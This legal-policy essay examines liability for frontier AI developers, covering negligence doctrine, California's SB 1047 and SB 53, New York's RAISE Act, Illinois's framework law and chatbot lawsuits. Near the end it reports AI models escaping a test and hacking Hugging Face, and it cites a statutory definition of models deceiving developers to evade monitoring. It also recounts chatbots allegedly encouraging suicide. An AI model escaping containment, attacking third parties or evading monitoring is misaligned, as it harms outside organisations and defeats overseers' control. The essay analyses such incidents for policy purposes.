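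Illinois's SB 3444, introduced in 2026, requires much less of developers. It would protect a frontier developer from liability for a critical harm if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Developers would have considerable certainty, because it is easy to check whether a document has been published. But a developer that met these conditions and was careless would owe the victims nothing, even if its protocol was poor. This design gives up the most of any here, because it would remove the legal reason to take ordinary care against the worst harms.

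A narrower safe harbour could protect certified developers from civil penalties and punitive damages but still let victims recover their losses. The protection could expire after a year and exclude any danger that the developer knew about but the certifier did not. Developers would then be safe from punishment for honest mistakes but still have a reason to investigate worrying test results. They would not have complete certainty, because they could still have to pay for harm that a court thought they should have prevented.

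## How a court would decide whether a developer took reasonable care

Suppose a developer is about to release a frontier model. Two of its four rivals pay outside biologists to spend several weeks trying to get each new model to help them make a dangerous pathogen. The developer skips this test, which would cost $5 million, and instead runs a cheap automated biology quiz, which shows nothing alarming. A year after the release, an attacker uses the model to make a pathogen that kills 38 people. The US Department of Transportation uses a figure of $13.2 million for each death, which puts the loss at about $500 million.

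The victims' families could sue for negligence under existing law. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, the Attorney General could also have sued for a penalty. In either suit, the developer would lose only if it was more likely than not that it had failed to take reasonable care. A jury would normally decide that question in the families' suit. A judge might have decided it in the Attorney General's, because the California Supreme Court held in 2020 that businesses have no right to a jury when the state seeks penalties under its unfair competition law.

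### The bill's four considerations

The California Legislature listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it implemented and followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol, in quality and implementation, was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
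- the quality and rigour of its work in investigating, documenting, evaluating and managing the model's risks of critical harm.

The bill did not assign weights to these considerations or make any of them conclusive, so a court that found a developer's protocol excellent would still have had to consider the others.

In the example, much would depend on whether the developer had promised the test with biologists in its protocol. If it had, skipping the test would count heavily against it. If it hadn't, the developer would have followed its protocol, and the two sides would argue instead about whether the protocol was good enough. The protocol was worse than those of two rivals and comparable to those of the other two.

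The lawyers would have searched the developer's files for evidence on the last consideration. The files might show that its scientists discussed the test and recorded why they expected the quiz to reveal the same abilities. They were wrong, but they did investigate the risk. The developer would be in a much worse position if its files contained only an email refusing the test because the launch date was close. Because the bill required developers to keep detailed test records, experts for both sides could also have rerun the quiz and argued about how much it should have revealed.

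All four considerations concern what the developer did before anyone was hurt, which might have discouraged a court from judging the release by its result. But they do not include the cost of a precaution or how much it reduces the risk. A court would have had to rely on the ordinary meaning of reasonable care to consider those.

### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand expressed the ordinary meaning of reasonable care as algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, a tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines of some barges in New York harbour. One barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose and hit a tanker. The tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help in time to save the barge.

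Hand wrote that whether the barge's owner had been careless depended on the burden of adequate precautions (B), the probability that the barge would break away (P) and the size of the loss if it did (L). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

Hand concluded that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours, because the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic and barges were constantly being moved.

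When a precaution would reduce a risk without eliminating it, P is the reduction in probability. In the example, L is $500 million and B is $5 million.

| Cut in the chance of the attack (percentage points) | Value of the test ($ million) | Was skipping it negligent? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | No |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | No |
| 1 | 5 | Break-even |
| 2 | 10 | Yes |
| 5 | 25 | Yes |

The developer should have run the test if the experts agree that it would have cut the chance by two percentage points, but could reasonably have skipped it if they agree on half a point. If their estimates range from 0.1 to 5 points, the test is worth anywhere from $0.5 million to $25 million, and a court can't decide the case using the formula alone.

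Experts could easily disagree by that much, because the estimate combines several guesses. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the model can give serious help with a pathogen, and a one-in-two chance that the biologists would discover this. The chance that the developer would then fix the problem is four in five, and the chance that somebody would otherwise use the ability in a successful attack is one in four. The test then cuts the chance of an attack by

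0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.02,

or two points. If an expert for the developer puts the chance of a successful attack at one in sixteen instead of one in four, the cut falls to half a point and the answer reverses.

The parties can also dispute the burden, B. If the test delays the release by two weeks and the developer loses $20 million in profit, B rises to $25 million, and the test must cut the chance of harm by more than five percentage points to be worth running. A court can also count what users lose by waiting. Ramakrishnan considers this an advantage of negligence over stricter forms of liability.

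A $5 million test is easier to justify when the possible catastrophe is much larger. If the loss could be $100 billion, the test is worth running even if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by only one in 20,000, so almost any developer should run it. However, nobody can show whether a test cuts the chance by one in 20,000 or one in two million, so experts could still disagree about expensive precautions, such as a six-month delay.

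California's standard jury instructions do not include Hand's formula. Under them, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Lawyers can still use Hand's reasoning to organise their evidence, and jurors would hear that the test cost $5 million. Jurors might compare that sum with the hundreds of millions the developer spent on training, although in the formula it is compared only with the risk.

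### What other developers do

A developer that cannot calculate the right amount of testing can compare its testing with its competitors', but matching them may not be enough. Hand held in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that following common practice does not always protect a defendant. Two tugs were towing coal barges along the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver, and few tug owners supplied them at the time. Hand held the tugs' owner responsible anyway, because receivers were cheap and useful, and "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

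Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, applies the same principle to AI. A developer cannot defend itself merely by meeting industry standards if the whole industry takes too little care. But Choi would not expect a reasonable developer to use cutting-edge research that few people have put into practice. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts generally treat a failure to meet industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, so falling below those standards hurts a developer's case more than meeting them helps it.

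The developer in the example has not broken with any custom, because the industry is divided. But the two rivals that run the test have shown that a similar company can run it and afford it. The developer might answer that the test was new and nobody had shown that it found anything the quiz missed. That would be a good defence unless one of those rivals had published a case where its biologists found a dangerous ability after the model had passed a quiz.

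Official guidance would probably do less to settle the point. Choi notes that NIST's risk management framework leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment" and that NIST acknowledges experts have not agreed on reliable ways to measure the risks. A family's lawyer could use more specific NIST guidance to prove that developers knew about biological misuse, but would struggle to find a required number of weeks in it.

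Courts give custom more weight when they judge doctors and lawyers. Under this "customary care" standard, a professional usually escapes liability by following a practice that some of the profession accepts, even if most colleagues reject it. Choi thinks this standard may suit AI developers better than reasonable care, because their methods are changing quickly and experts disagree about which are best. The standard would probably protect the developer in the example from liability, since two of its four rivals also skip the test. But hundreds of thousands of practitioners shape doctors' customs, while the five companies in the example would be setting the standard for their own lawsuits.

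Even in medicine, a court occasionally overrides custom. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a 32-year-old woman had lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Eye doctors did not routinely test people under 40, because only about one in 25,000 people in that age group had the disease. The Washington Supreme Court held her doctors negligent as a matter of law, reasoning that the test was simple, cheap and harmless and that blindness was a grave injury. Few courts have followed the decision. The Washington court did not account for the cost of testing thousands of healthy people or following up false alarms, and another court could make the same mistake about a test for AI models.

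### Breach of a statute

A statute can also help establish what care requires. Under negligence per se, California courts presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a law and so caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent, to someone the law was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a careful person who wanted to obey the law would have done. According to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the plaintiffs used such theories in four of the eight suits described in their motion to combine them.

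SB 1047 required developers to implement their protocols as written. If the developer had promised the biologists' test in its protocol and then skipped it, the families could have argued for the presumption in their own suit. The bill's central duty, to take reasonable care, would not have helped them in this way, because to prove a breach they would have had to show that the developer had not taken reasonable care, which they had to prove anyway.

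Breaking the bill's most precise rules would often not have caused the injury. If the developer reported the attack to the Attorney General after 80 hours instead of 72, it broke the law, but the delay did not cause the 38 deaths. A developer could also obey all of these rules and still lose in court.

### An attack by someone else

The developer did not make the pathogen, and Choi explains that people usually have no duty to stop others from causing harm. But he says courts make exceptions, including for a defendant who has increased the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers chased him at high speed and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld the jury's verdict against the station because the station should have foreseen that its contest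 would lead young people to race.

SB 1047 would have settled whether developers had a duty to guard against misuse. In the families' suit, the court would have to decide this under the general law. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect many courts to allow such suits if the misuse was foreseeable, but they note that some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable shootings. They attribute this partly to courts' fears that such liability would harm society or overwhelm the courts. Courts in different states might reach different answers about AI.

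Frontier developers would find it hard to argue that a biological attack was unforeseeable, since their own leaders have warned of one. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups, collects such warnings from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things will go "really, really badly", and Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. A general warning about AI does not prove that a company knew what a particular model could do, but it makes its failure to check harder to excuse.

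The families must still prove that the developer's carelessness caused the deaths, and they could fail because of the same estimates that established negligence. After the attack, everyone knows that the model had the dangerous ability and that somebody used it, so the remaining question is whether the test would have prevented the attack. The families must show that the probability of this was more than 50 per cent. The biologists had a one-in-two chance of finding the problem, and if they did, the developer had a four-in-five chance of fixing it, which gives a probability of only 40 per cent.

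The developer could therefore be careless under the Hand formula, because it refused to spend $5 million on a test worth $10 million, and still owe nothing. California's appeals courts have reached similar results in medical cases. If a patient's chance of survival was already below 50%, the family generally cannot recover damages from a doctor whose delay reduced it further. The best reply for the families suing the developer would be that if a single attacker found the ability, trained biologists would probably have found it too. A jury that believed this could rule in their favor.

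The Attorney General would have faced the same difficulty in seeking a penalty for the deaths. SB 1047 would also have allowed a penalty for a violation that posed an imminent threat, and for that the state would not have had to prove that a test would have stopped an attack. The bill would have been most useful to the state when a developer was careless but nobody could show that better care would have saved the victims.

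If the model had acted without a human attacker, the developer might have argued that the model's autonomy was to blame. Choi considers that defense weak, because the developer released an unpredictable system without proper controls. Ramakrishnan notes that California has since prohibited that defense by statute.

### Whether precedent would make the duty definite

Experience with data security offers some support for a general duty. The FTC has brought dozens of cases against companies with poor security and published its complaints, which list the failures it considers unreasonable. Although most of these cases settled, a company's lawyers can read the complaints and learn, for example, not to leave default passwords in place, as Wyndham allegedly did. Choi notes that the FTC and the Center for Internet Security have begun to compile lists of the worst practices, and recommends a similar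 list for AI. California's Attorney General could have helped developers in the same way by publicly explaining each suit.

Lists of inexcusable conduct rarely establish how much care is enough. Choi observes that people have tried and failed for years to define "reasonable" software development. Experts are split into rival camps, and there is little evidence that one camp's methods are safer than another's.

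Legal claims can lead to better safety standards, as they have in medicine. In the 1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists began studying the files of closed malpractice claims. Many patients had suffered brain damage or died because nobody noticed in time that they were not getting enough oxygen. The findings supported the routine use of monitors that measure oxygen in a patient's blood and carbon dioxide in the breath. Anaesthetists could learn from these claims because the same kind of accident kept happening.

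With luck, AI catastrophes will be rare. The few that occur may produce little law because, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, parties settle the vast majority of viable tort claims before judgment, and the rest can take years or even decades. A decision in 2034 about a model released in 2027 might concern tests that developers no longer run.

Even a trial gives limited guidance, because whether a defendant took reasonable care is normally a question of fact, and one jury's answer does not bind the next. Two juries could hear the same evidence about the same skipped test and disagree. Judges sometimes try to turn such questions into rules of law, with mixed results. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), Justice Holmes wrote that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure that no train is coming must stop and get out to look. Seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*,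 the Supreme Court limited that rule. Justice Cardozo explained that getting out was often futile and sometimes dangerous, since a train might arrive while the driver was walking back to the car.

Hindsight makes verdicts still harder to predict. In an experiment published by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski in 1995, people judged whether a city should pay for extra protection against a flood. One group considered the evidence as if at a planning hearing, and 24 per cent wanted the protection. Another group considered the same evidence as if at a trial after a flood, and 57 per cent found the city negligent for not providing it. The researchers asked a third group, which also judged the city after a flood, to think first of ways events might have turned out differently, but 56 per cent still found the city negligent.

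The participants were not jurors in a real trial, but if jurors behave similarly, a developer could skip a test that three-quarters of people would have considered unnecessary and then lose before a jury that knows about the deaths. This supports Andrew Ng's complaint about the future jury. The records that SB 1047 required might have reminded a court what the developer knew at the time, though the result from Kamin and Rachlinski's third group suggests that a reminder alone is not enough.

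Opponents also doubted that judges and juries could understand AI safety testing. Courts already decide cases about drugs and aircraft by hearing experts, and a judge can appoint an independent one. Independent experts on frontier models would be harder to find, because many people who know how to test the models work for the companies that build them. Still, the lack of cases is a more serious obstacle than the judges' lack of training, because experts can explain to a court how a test works but have no accident data to give it.

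### Lawsuits over chatbots

Courts have begun to apply tort law to frontier developers, mostly in cases about people whom chatbots allegedly drove to suicide, delusion or violence. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida suit Megan Garcia brought over her son's death, the company argued that she had not identified any legal duty and that product liability does not apply to a service. George Mason University reproduces these arguments. Judge Anne Conway let the negligence claim and most of the others go forward and treated the Character.AI chatbot as a product, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*.

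Judge Conway decided only whether Garcia's allegations, if true, could support a claim, not whether the company had been careless or its product was defective. Ramakrishnan reports that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and four related ones, so no jury will decide what reasonable care required.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges, under both strict product liability and negligence, that ChatGPT was badly designed and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. According to the family's lawyer, quoted in ThePrint, part of OpenAI's defence was that Adam had broken its terms of use. If courts widely accepted that defence, developers could reduce their liability by writing stricter terms. The defence would not work against the victims of a pathogen made with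 an AI model's help, because they would never have agreed to any terms.

San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), issued on 3 February, combined *Raine* with eleven other suits against OpenAI and paused challenges to the complaints until a trial judge took over. It does not address duty or defect. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge later refused to pause a separate case about a man who killed his mother and then himself. That ruling was also only procedural.

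California courts might not follow Judge Conway in Florida, who treated a chatbot as a product. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that the jury never considered the product liability claims, because the court had held that social media platforms are not products. The negligence claim survived, which is some evidence that the existing duty of care can apply to new technology without a special statute.

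The attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states chiefly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. A developer can lose such a case for exaggerating its precautions, even if they were adequate. The complaints also allege insufficient safety testing, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. If a court rules on that count, the ruling may be more informative about frontier safety than the rest of the litigation.

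We can learn little about catastrophic risk from most of these cases. The alleged victims are usually the chatbot's own users, and the harm developed over many conversations that the company could have monitored. There have also been enough similar incidents for a developer to study what went wrong. In a pathogen attack, by contrast, a user trying to avoid notice would commit a crime that injured strangers, and the developer would have no earlier attacks to learn from.

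Two suits are closer, because they involve people whom users allegedly harmed or threatened. A woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. The company replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In San Francisco, another woman alleges that OpenAI did not intervene after she gave it the name of a user who was harassing her with ChatGPT's help. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes her claim that the company negligently gave access to people it should have known were likely to endanger others.

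A judge in the harassment case temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked, though the company said it had already suspended the account (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). The order was an emergency measure and did not establish that OpenAI owed the woman a duty. If a court eventually finds a duty because she had given a specific warning, that decision would help little in a case where nobody had reported the attacker.

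The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its allies have made the most direct attempt to bring catastrophic risk before a court. They are seeking an injunction under California's unfair competition law rather than suing for negligence, which would require an injury. They allege that the five defendant companies cannot reliably control their systems. Private plaintiffs under the unfair competition law must show that they have lost money or property, so the court may dismiss the case without considering how much care the companies should take.

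### Negligence, strict liability and malfunctions

Many legal scholars would rather replace negligence than wait for courts to clarify it. Weil and others favour strict liability, which courts already impose for some abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but note that courts are reluctant to add new activities.

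Under strict liability, the developer, not the court, would decide whether the $5 million test was necessary. If it believed that the test would cut the chance of a $500 million harm by two percentage points, running it would save $10 million in expected damages. This works well if the developer knows more than anyone else about how to prevent harm and can afford to pay for it. Choi objects that if developers do not know how to prevent harm at reasonable cost, strict liability merely penalises them. He concedes that people who think AI is not ready for release should still prefer it.

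Strict liability would remove most uncertainty about the standard of care, but hardly anyone who called SB 1047 vague would have welcomed it. Dean Ball criticised the bill partly because he feared it would amount to strict liability in practice.

Ramakrishnan defends negligence because it covers more of what developers do than product liability does. Product liability generally depends on a commercial sale or distribution, so it may not cover a model that is stolen, used only internally or given away. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, a negligence claim could address whether OpenAI took reasonable care in running the test, whether or not its models count as products.

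Ramakrishnan would fill two gaps in existing law. Negligence law seldom compensates people for purely financial or emotional harm, so a customer defrauded by an AI sales agent may have no claim, even if the developer was careless. He wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. The victims of the 50,000 romance scams could then sue a careless developer.

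The other gap is in proof, because an injured person may have to spend heavily on experts to discover what went wrong inside a developer. Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine modelled partly on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). *Res ipsa loquitur* lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident that rarely happens without it, such as a barrel falling from a warehouse window. Under the malfunction doctrine, if a chatbot encouraged a child to commit suicide, the jury could find the developer negligent from the chatbot's behaviour alone. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

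This would make lawsuits cheaper and more predictable for victims, but would give developers little guidance on how much testing is enough. It might help the families in the pathogen case if the model had openly given a stranger instructions for a weapon, since people expect a model to refuse. If the attacker had instead obtained the same help through hundreds of innocent-looking questions, it would not be obvious that the model had malfunctioned, and the families would again have to prove that a careful developer would have paid for the biologists.

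## Replacing the duty of care with a duty to publish and follow a safety framework

After the veto, state legislators mostly stopped asking courts to judge whether a frontier developer had been careful enough. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, to report serious incidents and not to mislead the public. None of the three laws specifies how safe a model has to be. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of an emerging consensus around this approach.

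To judge the developer that skipped a $5 million test with outside biologists, a court applying a duty of reasonable care has to decide whether a careful developer would have paid for the test. Under a framework law, the court only has to read what the developer promised. If the developer promised the test in its framework, it broke the law by skipping it, even if the test would have been a waste of money and nobody was hurt. If it promised only the automated quiz and ran it, it complied with the law despite the 38 deaths.

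### What the developer gains and the state gives up

A developer has little reason to complain that such a law is vague, because it wrote most of the requirements itself. It does not have to guess how a jury will estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The future jury Andrew Ng describes might think in 2030 that a framework from 2026 was weak, but under these laws that opinion would not matter. Officials also have less room to target companies they dislike, since they have to point to a broken promise, a missed deadline or a false statement.

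With this change, the state gives up the power to require a stronger safety framework, so a developer that adopts a weak one and follows it complies with the law. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that California's version requires developers to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", then be honest about it and not violate it.

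These laws also discourage ambitious promises more than SB 1047 would have, because a court cannot fault a developer for promising less in its framework than its rivals do.

California had tried the same design on websites. Since 2004 it has required commercial sites that collect Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy and comply with it. A company could satisfy that law by announcing that it might share data with unnamed partners, and many policies were about that broad. The policies were still useful because the Federal Trade Commission could sue companies that broke them. But in 2018 California added a law that gave people rights over their data, such as the right to stop a company from selling it.

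Framework laws leave ordinary negligence law in place. The families in the pathogen case could still sue and use the framework as evidence of what the developer knew and what it had chosen not to do.

### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53's approach "very light-touch". In July 2024, Anthropic had asked for a law requiring developers to publish a protocol and tell the truth about it, without the state dictating its contents. SB 53 roughly enacted that request, but left out Anthropic's proposal that the quality of the protocol help decide a developer's liability after a catastrophe.

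The act applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the official digest reproduced by CalMatters. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use.

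The word "how" limits these requirements. For example, the framework must describe how the developer approaches using outside evaluators, but the act does not set a number of evaluators or weeks. A developer could arguably satisfy that item by stating frankly that it seldom uses outside evaluators.

Other parts of the act are ordinary rules. According to National Law Review, a developer must review its framework every year and update it within 30 days of a material change. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

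The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for the smallest company in the large-developer category. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation would have been $100 million for a model whose training compute cost $1 billion. The lower maximum weakens even the duty to keep promises. A developer that promised the biologists' test and then skipped it would save $5 million and risk a $1 million penalty, so it would profit if the penalty were the only consequence. It would still have to consider its reputation, the chance that a court would count several violations, and how a jury would view the broken promise if someone later died.

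SB 53 still uses open-ended terms. Its definition of catastrophic risk, as set out in Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), depends on whether a risk is "foreseeable and material" and whether a model would "materially contribute" to the harm. The act also forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses statements that were made in good faith and were "reasonable under the circumstances". A California court may therefore still have to decide whether a frontier developer acted reasonably, but in what it said rather than in the precautions it took.

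These terms matter less in SB 53 than similar ones did in SB 1047, where a developer's view of "unreasonable risk" determined whether it could release a model at all. A developer that cannot tell whether a risk is "material" under SB 53 can cover it in the framework to be safe, though this adds a few pages and another commitment to keep.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature at first chose something closer to SB 1047. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 required developers to write a safety protocol. It also prohibited them from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", so a developer could have followed its protocol perfectly and still broken the law.

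Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on condition that the legislature change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her signing memorandum, in which she objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". This is the vagueness objection, or something very close to it, and it succeeded. Newsom had not raised it in his veto message.

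The resulting amendment, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act into line with California's law. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendment removed the ban on deployment. New York also dropped a plan for yearly outside audits. Cooley dates that change to the same amendment, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places it in an earlier draft.

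Removing the ban was an odd way to fix its lack of specificity. The legislature could have defined unreasonable risk more precisely, listed minimum safeguards or told a regulator to set them. Removing the ban instead made the law clearer but also much less demanding.

New York did add a specialist regulator. The Department of Financial Services can write regulations under the act and enforce it, and large developers must file disclosure statements with the state every two years and help pay for the office. MultiState notes that the department may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", which would let it demand more information about a developer's testing but would not obviously let it order more testing. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the amended act's effective date as 1 January 2027, so the act has no enforcement record yet.

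### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It imposes the familiar duties to publish a framework, issue transparency reports before deployment and report incidents (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). It is also the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

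Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists penalties under the Illinois law of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can seek them. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits do not start until January 2028.

One weakness of a framework law is that outsiders cannot easily see whether a company did what it promised, and an audit addresses this. Checking promises is more manageable for auditors than deciding whether a developer took reasonable care, as SB 1047 would have required. But an auditor who thinks a framework promises far too little testing has no clear ground for reporting a breach.

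The audits also need auditors with the relevant expertise, as New Zealand's leaky homes and the Nimrod crash showed. California has begun to address this with new laws that its governor's office describes as the nation's first standards for independent audits and assessments of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

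One state, Colorado, did enact a duty of "reasonable care" for AI developers. Governor Jared Polis signed its AI Act in May 2024, three months before SB 1047 adopted the phrase. The act concerned "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make or heavily influence important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* contrasts this with SB 53, which regulates the development of frontier models regardless of their use.

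Developers had a duty of care covering "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination. Those that met the act's specific requirements received a rebuttable presumption that they had fulfilled this duty. Businesses that used the systems owed a similar duty, and only the state's attorney general could enforce either one.

Colorado's duty should have been easier to apply than SB 1047's. American courts have decided discrimination cases for decades, and a lender can compare its approval rates across thousands of applicants, while an AI developer has no similar data on how often its model would cause a pandemic. Businesses still complained that they could not tell what the act required, and Governor Polis signed it with reservations and urged legislators to improve it.

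Colorado's legislators could not agree on a replacement in 2025. In a special session that August, they moved the starting date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. This meant that for more than two years after the duty was enacted, companies did not have to comply with it and courts had no chance to interpret it. The history shows that a legislature can pass such a duty, but that a presumption of compliance was not enough to make businesses comfortable with it. We cannot tell from this history whether the duty would have made systems fairer.

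### How good the frameworks are

If developers set their own standards, the effect of these laws depends on how high those standards are. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Almost none of the companies put a number on how much risk they would tolerate or said which model abilities would make them pause development.

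A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. So a court that compared each company's framework with those of its rivals, as SB 1047 provided, could have made the weaker companies improve a good deal, but it would have had more trouble getting any company to go beyond what the industry already did. The criteria reflect the researchers' view of good risk management, and nobody has shown that companies with higher scores have safer models. A company may also do more or less than its framework promises.

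A developer can keep a safety promise out of the framework it publishes to comply with the law. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older voluntary policy as a separate document. Its best-known pledge, not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance, was in the voluntary policy, and the company dropped it in February 2026. A firm that wants to experiment with strict commitments has a decent reason to keep them out of a document that the state can enforce, but the public then cannot rely on them.

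The Carnegie report of November 2026 presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence, and the act's supporters do not claim that it settles how much care is enough. Legislators who act too early may lock in bad policies, but waiting may leave the public exposed, so the state makes companies disclose what they know and uses that to write better laws later. The report recommends that government bodies verify what companies claim, and treats how detailed a framework should be as a choice California still has to make. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

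This is a good argument for SB 53 as a first step, but a weaker one for stopping there, because the evidence is useful only if someone later has the authority to act on it.

### Enforcement in the first year

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its safety framework when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that the framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it did not think this one could do.

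According to Fortune, the group answered that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. The California Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

This dispute matters for the notice complaint because letting developers write their own terms was supposed to remove the uncertainty, yet the first argument was about what those terms meant. A vague duty under SB 1047 would have worried the developer, but a vague framework helps it, because it can choose the reading that suits it. Courts usually interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, and a judge reluctant to impose a penalty might well give the developer the benefit of the doubt.

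In the second, much larger episode, OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face. California concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The act's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. It covers stolen weights or loss of control of a model if someone dies or is injured. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The legislature had written a fairly precise rule, but the first serious case, a break-in at another company that injured nobody, did not fit easily into any of these categories.

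SB 1047 might have required OpenAI to report the incident, because its definition of a reportable incident included a model acting in ways that no user had asked for, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that the increase was demonstrable, but an escape followed by a successful hack is strong evidence. This assumes that the models had used enough computing power for the bill to cover them.

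Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that by the end of September OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models. It quotes a statement by Attorney General Rob Bonta that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility to ensure" that their models do not carry out or enable cyberattacks, including during testing. Taken literally, a responsibility to "ensure" this would be stricter than anything SB 1047 required.

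Bonta had opened a formal investigation in August, and his office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In mid-November he sued, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state also accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety (AP, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026).

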